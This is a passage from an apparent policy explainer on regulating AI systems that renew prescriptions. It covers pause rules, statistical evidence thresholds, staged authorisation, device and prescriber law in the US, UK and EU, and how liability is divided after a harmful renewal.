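The owner should be able to pause the AI without anyone else's approval, at night if necessary, but widening its use should need a committee's approval. Some patients will run out of tablets during a pause, so the plan needs a short emergency supply for those who can safely take it.

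If reviewers check 3,000 renewals and find none harmful, we can be 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the rate of harmful renewals is below 1 in 1,000, provided the reviewers can recognise harm. Requiring this result before widening the AI's use is demanding, because an AI that makes one harmful renewal in 10,000 still has a 26% chance of failing.

The rule specifies the first 3,000 reviews because repeated attempts would give an unsafe AI more chances to pass by luck. If the hospital instead let the AI expand after any month with no harmful renewals among 1,000 reviews, an AI with a harmful rate of 1 in 500 would have a 14% chance of passing in a given month, but a more than 80% chance of passing at least once in a year. An AI that fails should therefore get another attempt only after someone has found the cause and fixed it.

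### Whether monitoring can replace evidence before approval

In its paper, the FDA asks whether it should accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device in return for more monitoring after launch. According to Crowell & Moring, this monitoring could include repeating the original tests at intervals, having clinicians review samples of real cases, and checking for drift.

Innolitics, which has lobbied since 2024 to trade studies before approval for monitoring after launch, argues that an early study tests only one version of a product in one group of patients, months before launch. Monitoring follows the product as it changes and can find failures that nobody predicted. Companies also have to pay for early studies before they have any revenue, and some go bankrupt. Innolitics has an interest in this change because such companies are its clients. But it is right about unpredictable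 failures, since no affordable trial would find an error that occurs once in 10,000 decisions.

Lenz is more sceptical that the trade will work in practice. FDA guidance already allows data collected after approval to fill some gaps, but in her experience the agency has been reluctant to rely on it. She thinks the monitoring may require new legal powers, a question the FDA deliberately leaves open. She also notes that the paper doesn't explain how developers should derive their pass marks. The company and the FDA need a sound pass mark to tell when performance has fallen too far.

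The lawyer Kayla Cristales told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA may end up "heavily relying on the companies themselves to provide updates". A company that finds a problem in its own product has a financial reason to treat it as minor. Independent reviewers and access to hospital outcomes would reduce this risk, but they would also reduce the savings that make delegation attractive.

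If reviewers check a 10% sample of decisions, about ten patients receive a harmful decision before reviewers find the first. For an acne cream, that may mean ten people with peeling skin, which is acceptable in exchange for getting a useful product sooner. For losartan, it could mean ten people with dangerous potassium levels. Monitoring is an even worse substitute for evidence before approval when harm takes years to appear, as when a drug fails to prevent a stroke. For treatments whose harms are serious or slow to appear, the FDA should ask for both strong evidence before approval and monitoring afterwards.

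A decision may be far off. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy case by case. It cleared the first devices with change plans in 2020, before Congress had explicitly authorised such plans.

### Learner plates for new models

A UK proposal would limit how many patients are exposed to a new AI model while its safety and performance are still uncertain. On 10 September 2026, the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body set up by the MHRA, recommended staged authorisation. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) compares this to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. A new model would start under close supervision and tight limits, and would receive fuller authorisation once it had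 been shown to be safe and to perform well in real use.

According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the early stages could take place at healthcare providers that have shown they are ready for AI, with extra risk controls and a plan for collecting evidence. Contracts between manufacturers and providers would set out who runs which controls, so that frontline staff aren't responsible for everything after launch.

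For the blood pressure AI, a first stage might allow 2,000 renewals at three hospitals, with a pharmacist approving each one first. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful, the AI would propose about two harmful renewals, and the pharmacists would have a chance to stop both. But 2,000 renewals can't show that an error is rarer than about 1 in 700, so the next stage should still be small. Well-prepared hospitals may also get better results than the same AI would produce at a hospital with slow laboratory results and no spare pharmacists. Jennifer Dixon, a member of the Commission who heads the Health Foundation, said that the real test will be whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to monitor AI at this scale.

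The MHRA's announcement explains how a system moves up a stage but gives no criteria for moving it back. The Commission recommends continuous monitoring, stronger enforcement powers and fines, which would help the regulator notice problems and act on them. The regulator would still need rules like the clinic's, such as a return to advance approval after a serious injury. Utah already has such a rule for Nolla's acne program. A switch to a new language model should probably also send a product back a stage, because its promotion was based on the old model's record.

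The Commission had earlier discussed a different idea, "earned autonomy", which would give more freedom to companies rather than to AI systems. A developer with a strong record of responsible practice might get a quicker review before its products reach the market. According to the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary minutes* (2026), members at the February 2026 meeting thought this would depend on the company's culture, its digital skills and how well it monitored its existing products. The chair described the model as theoretical and not under active development.

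A company's good record is useful evidence that it will report problems and fix them, but weaker evidence about a new product. A company that has safely run an appointment system for ten years may have no experience of what happens when software renews losartan for someone with failing kidneys. Earned autonomy could therefore justify less paperwork about how a company monitors its products, but each new AI should still start under close supervision.

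## Approval and legal responsibility

A regulator that authorises an AI product in stages still doesn't decide whether the AI may prescribe. Most countries regulate medical products under one set of laws and medical professionals under another. An AI that manages treatment resembles both, because a company sells it and it chooses drugs as a doctor would. It may need permission under both sets of laws, and a patient it harms may be able to sue over a faulty product, negligent care or both.

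### Products and professionals in US law

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical devices, including software that its maker intends for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. A state can't exempt a manufacturer from FDA review. The states license doctors and other professionals and decide who may prescribe. The FDA doesn't control individual prescribing decisions, such as which blood pressure drug a doctor chooses.

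UpDoc fits this division well. The FDA cleared the software, and a licensed clinician prescribes the insulin and sets the limits within which the dose can change. Doctronic has permission only from Utah, which made exceptions to its laws on licensing, scope of practice, professional conduct and telehealth prescribing, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

Courts have barely begun to decide how to classify medical chatbots, according to Law360. Rachel Sher, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told the publication that the classification depends on whether the maker intends the chatbot to give medical advice or only general guidance.

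### Software that only advises a clinician

In 2016 Congress excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. To qualify, the software has to meet four conditions:

| Condition | Tool that suggests a blood pressure drug to a doctor | AI that renews prescriptions by itself |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a glucose sensor's | Meets it if it uses only the written record | Meets it if it uses only text |
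| It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Meets it | Goes further, because it also issues the renewal |
| It supports a health professional or gives them recommendations | Meets it | Fails, because it acts for the patient directly |
| It lets the professional check the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software | Meets it if it shows the guideline and the facts it used | Fails, because no professional checks before the drug goes out |

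An AI that acts for a patient fails the last two conditions, however accurate it is. Better explanations wouldn't help, because there is no clinician to read them. Nolla's acne program, for example, probably fails the first condition too, because it analyses a scan of the face. The FDA's device rules can apply to a product that fails, though failing doesn't make it illegal.

Doctronic's position is less clear while a physician approves every renewal. The physician receives a recommendation and the interview it is based on, which is close to what the exemption describes. But the AI also deals directly with patients, and the exemption covers only support for professionals. Once renewals go out before anyone reviews them, Doctronic could no longer rely on the exemption.

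In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its interpretation of the four conditions, although the law stayed the same. Under its 2022 guidance, software that named one specific treatment instead of listing options usually counted as a device. The FDA now generally doesn't intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency can withdraw this enforcement discretion without new legislation.

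Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, expect many generative tools that suggest diagnoses or take medical histories to reach clinics without the FDA review that the old policy would probably have required. The new policy loosens the requirements much less for near-autonomous systems. Arnold & Porter point out that the guidance still distinguishes software that supports a professional's judgement from software that replaces it.

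A single new feature or marketing claim may also end a product's exemption, according to Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026). For example, if a company sells a tool that drafts renewals for doctors and then adds a setting that sends them without approval, the product now makes the decision, even though the underlying model is the same.

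### Whether Utah's waiver is enough

Sara Gerke, Ravi Parikh and Glenn Cohen argued in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2026 that Utah's pilot raises federal legal questions that a state waiver can't settle. Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, describes two of them in Technology Networks' *Autonomous AI Prescription Renewals Raise Clinical and Legal Concerns*.

One legal question is whether the AI is a medical device. If it is, the FDA would typically have to authorise it before patients use it, even in a pilot, and Gerke says it doesn't appear to have gone through that review. According to the advocacy group Public Citizen, the journal article concludes that the AI "should probably be considered a device". Doctronic's own claim that its assessment "mirrors the clinical decision-making process a licensed physician would follow", quoted in *The First AI Drug Prescriber*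 (Aaron and Robertson, 2026), supports this conclusion.

Federal law also might not allow an AI to authorise a refill at all. It requires authorisation from a prescriber, whom it describes as a "practitioner licensed by law". Gerke reads this as a licensed human. Public Citizen considers it unclear whether "practitioner" could include an AI, and thinks Congress or the courts may have to decide. If a pharmacy dispenses a drug without a valid prescription, the drug counts as misbranded, and selling it is a crime.

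According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute, Utah and Doctronic reply that prescribing is part of the practice of medicine, which the states regulate. Zach Boyd, who runs Utah's AI office, likewise told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that the state has its own scope-of-practice and professional practice laws.

This reply is partly persuasive on the prescriber question, because "licensed by law" normally means licensed under state law. But Utah hasn't licensed Doctronic's AI. As Stanford HAI, an AI institute at Stanford University, explains, the state made a weaker commitment: it agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

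The reply doesn't answer the device question, because a state's control over prescribing doesn't include the power to clear a device. Penn LDI also concludes from FDA guidance that Doctronic's AI meets the definition of a device.

Doctronic has a better practical defence for now. It told Fierce Healthcare, in *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, that physicians oversee every prescription in the first phase. While they do, a licensed human authorises each renewal, so the prescriber objection is weak. That objection would apply fully once renewals went out before a physician reviewed them. The device objection doesn't depend on the phase in the same way.

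Utah exempted Nolla's program from its requirement for a licensed prescriber. Nolla's chief executive said in an interview reported by HealthDay that each prescription will still carry a clinician's name, even though no person writes it. It is hard to see how a clinician could have authorised a prescription for a patient whose case they never saw.

In practice, the outcome depends on the FDA. Gerke told the Illinois News Bureau that the pilot "might be a violation of the law", but that the agency might choose not to act. The FDA has since signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. This protects Doctronic only while the FDA holds that position, and a later commissioner or a judge in an injury case could disagree.

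### The prescriber bill and other proposals

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238) would let AI qualify as a prescriber if the state authorises it and the FDA approves it, according to ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025). Stephan Fihn, a physician at the University of Washington, noted that the bill doesn't specify which drugs an AI could prescribe, in which settings, or whether a physician would have to review its decisions.

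Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill in January 2025, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee. His similar bill from 2023 never got out of committee. Penn LDI still described the 2025 bill as pending after the Utah pilot began, and no later progress is apparent. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

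Senator Bill Cassidy published a broader draft bill, the PATIENT AI Act, on 29 October 2026. It would specify which AI products the FDA oversees and which fall to the government's health IT office, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026). It would also require a public meeting on how to divide liability among care providers, insurers, developers and others. Cassidy is taking comments until 1 December. He leaves the Senate at the end of the year, according to Mintz's *FDA In Flux* (2026), so someone else would have to take the bill forward.

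One idea in the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper could make approval more informative. Developers of general-purpose models could give the FDA confidential information about a model, which device makers could then refer to in their own applications. The paper is not guidance and does not change the rules. It received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The comment period closed on 19 October, and the FDA does not appear to have issued a follow-up document by late November.

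### Device rules and accountability in the UK

Under UK regulations from 2002, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The manufacturer must show that the software meets safety requirements before selling it. An outside body checks the evidence for higher-risk products, but the regulations have traditionally put much medical software in the lowest class, where manufacturers certify their own products.

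An AI that meets the device rules still can't legally prescribe, because the Human Medicines Regulations 2012 reserve prescribing for listed professionals, including doctors, dentists and suitably qualified nurses and pharmacists. An English clinic could let an AI draft a renewal for a pharmacist to sign, but copying the later stages of Nolla's program would require a change in the law.

A public consultation by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents disagreed that the present device rules are sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The law firm Browne Jacobson summarises the findings in *AI in healthcare* as support for significant reform but not a complete overhaul.

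The Commission's September 2026 report recommended staged authorisation, continuous monitoring, stronger powers for the MHRA and easy public access to information about AI devices. It also warned that clinicians could be blamed for an AI's failures. But it made no specific recommendation on updating product liability law, which disappointed Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors (quoted in Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*). This is an important gap because commissioners had agreed at an early meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption, according to the National AI Commission minutes.

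None of these recommendations has legal force yet. The government will respond to them separately, according to MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

### Device law and the AI Act in the EU

Under EU medicines law, a prescription must be issued by a qualified professional, and member states decide who qualifies. As in the UK, approving the software therefore doesn't authorise it to prescribe.

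Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs treatment decisions is at least class IIa on a scale of I, IIa, IIb and III. The class is higher if a wrong decision, for example about blood thinners, could cause serious harm or death. An independent organisation called a notified body must assess any product in class IIa or above before it goes on sale.

The AI Act (2024) adds to these rules. It classes an AI medical device as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment. The manufacturer can have the notified body check both sets of requirements in one procedure.

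The added requirements include human oversight. The manufacturer must design the AI so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The Act doesn't require a doctor to approve each decision, but oversight has to suit the risk and the AI's autonomy. Monthly checks might be enough for acne creams but would be much harder to defend for blood thinners, because a patient could bleed to death before the next check.

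These duties are not yet in force. The EU has postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, and from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as the triage of emergency patients. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amending law had taken effect. The Medical Device Regulation applies in the meantime. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act where most high-risk duties don't apply directly, so the oversight duty may change before it takes effect.

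### Who pays for a harmful renewal

Suppose a 70-year-old man in Utah takes the blood thinner apixaban to prevent a stroke. While he is visiting Ohio, a hospital doctor finds a stomach ulcer and tells him to stop the drug until the ulcer heals. He misunderstands, and two weeks later he asks an AI to renew his prescription.

In an invented case, a clinic uses an AI that it bought from a separate developer. The AI asks a patient whether he is bleeding, and he says no. He mentions that he was in hospital recently, but the AI doesn't ask why. It recommends renewing his prescription for 90 days, and a doctor approves the renewal after half a minute. The patient then bleeds heavily and needs weeks of hospital treatment. Whoever he sues, he must also show that the renewal caused the bleeding.

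The patient could sue the developer, arguing that the AI's design was defective because it didn't follow up on a hospital stay before renewing a blood thinner. US courts disagree about whether software is a product. If the court treats it as one, he may not have to prove that the developer was careless. The developer might respond that its terms of service disclaim liability, as Doctronic's do, according to Stanford Law School. But US courts often refuse to enforce such terms when a patient receives negligent care.

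Devices that have passed the FDA's strictest review, premarket approval, are protected from many claims under state law. Devices with the more common 510(k) clearance, such as UpDoc, mostly aren't, and products that the FDA never reviewed have no such protection. Utah's AI office says that companies in the state's pilot scheme remain responsible for their actions and that participation isn't an endorsement, according to The Western Journal's *AI Is Replacing Doctors Already*.

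A clinic is usually liable for the negligence of doctors it employs. It can also be at fault itself, for example if it knew that the AI had no access to hospital records and offered it to patients on blood thinners anyway. It may also have agreed, in an indemnification clause in its contract, to cover the developer's losses. The AMA's October 2026 liability framework targets such clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026).

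Courts usually judge the reviewing doctor by what a reasonably careful doctor would have done. The patient mentioned a hospital stay in the interview, so approving the drug without asking about the stay looks careless. The claim against the doctor would be much weaker if the patient hadn't mentioned it, and weaker still if the doctor reviewed only a 10% sample of cases that didn't include his. Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) suggests that using AI could become part of the standard of care, in which case a doctor might also have to justify ignoring a correct warning from the AI.

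A malpractice insurer pays what the doctor or clinic owes a harmed patient, within the terms of the policy. Patients don't normally sue it directly. The insurer might refuse to pay if the policy covers only decisions by licensed professionals and an AI made the decision, so a clinic should check the wording before it starts using the AI. The patient's health insurer pays for the patient's hospital treatment and may then try to recover the cost from whoever caused the harm.

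Suppose a jury values the harm at $1 million and assigns 50% of the fault to the developer, 20% to the clinic, 10% to the doctor and 20% to the patient for not following the hospital's instructions. In Utah, each defendant generally owes only its own share.

| | Everyone pays their share | The clinic has indemnified the developer | The developer is bankrupt and uninsured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays | $500,000 | $0 | $0 |
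| Clinic pays | $200,000 | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| Doctor pays | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Patient receives | $800,000 | $800,000 | $300,000 |

The indemnification clause more than triples what the clinic pays, although the clinic's share of the fault is the same. If the developer can't pay, the patient loses more than half of his compensation. Before signing, a clinic should therefore read the clause and ask for proof that the developer is insured.

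In England, an NHS patient would normally claim against the NHS organisation that provided the treatment. The patient would still have to prove negligence, but a state-backed scheme would pay if the claim succeeded, so it would matter less if the AI developer were bankrupt. NHS Resolution, which runs these schemes, has published guidance on how they apply to AI (NHS Resolution).

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a new product liability directive, which explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient who can show that a defect caused the harm won't have to prove carelessness. If the technology makes the defect too difficult to prove, a court can presume there was one once the patient has shown that it is likely. The rules cover only products that go on the market after 9 December 2026.

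### When the doctor takes the blame

A "liability sink" is a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over, much as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer chip. A doctor who signs off on an AI's decisions could easily become one.

Suppose a doctor approves 400 renewals a day at 30 seconds each, on 220 days a year. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful and the doctor catches 60% of those, about 35 harmful renewals a year will go out with the doctor's approval. Some of these will contain no visible clue to the harm. The doctor could catch more by spending longer on each renewal, but the clinic decides how much time to allow.

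Reviewers who see only escalated cases have even less control. Goodman and Morgan compare them to a school principal who doesn't know there is a problem until a student turns up at the office.

Medical Protection argues that responsibility should lie with those best able to control or reduce a risk. Similarly, the AMA's framework for AI agents assigns accountability by authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm, according to Kallur. In November the AMA went further by adopting a policy that vendors, manufacturers or distributors should be liable when a defective AI product harms a patient, NewsBreak reports. Both organisations represent doctors' interests. That doesn't make them wrong, but a rule that protected doctors completely would give them less reason to ask about the hospital stay.

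The AMA's four criteria work reasonably well in the apixaban case. The developer chose the AI's questions, so it should answer for the missing follow-up question. The clinic should answer for allowing only half a minute per review when it knew that the AI had no access to hospital records. The doctor should answer for overlooking the hospital stay, which was in the interview, but not for missing an ulcer that nobody had mentioned.

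Dividing responsibility can also make it harder for injured patients to get compensation. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, welcomes the Commission's emphasis on shared responsibility and says that no single organisation can manage AI's risks. But a patient with three possible defendants may have to find out which one made the mistake, and the evidence may be in software logs that only the developer can read. Mintz reports that the AMA itself warns that unclear liability could leave patients unable to recover damages. A clinic can reduce this problem with a contract that requires the developer to keep those logs and hand them over after an injury.
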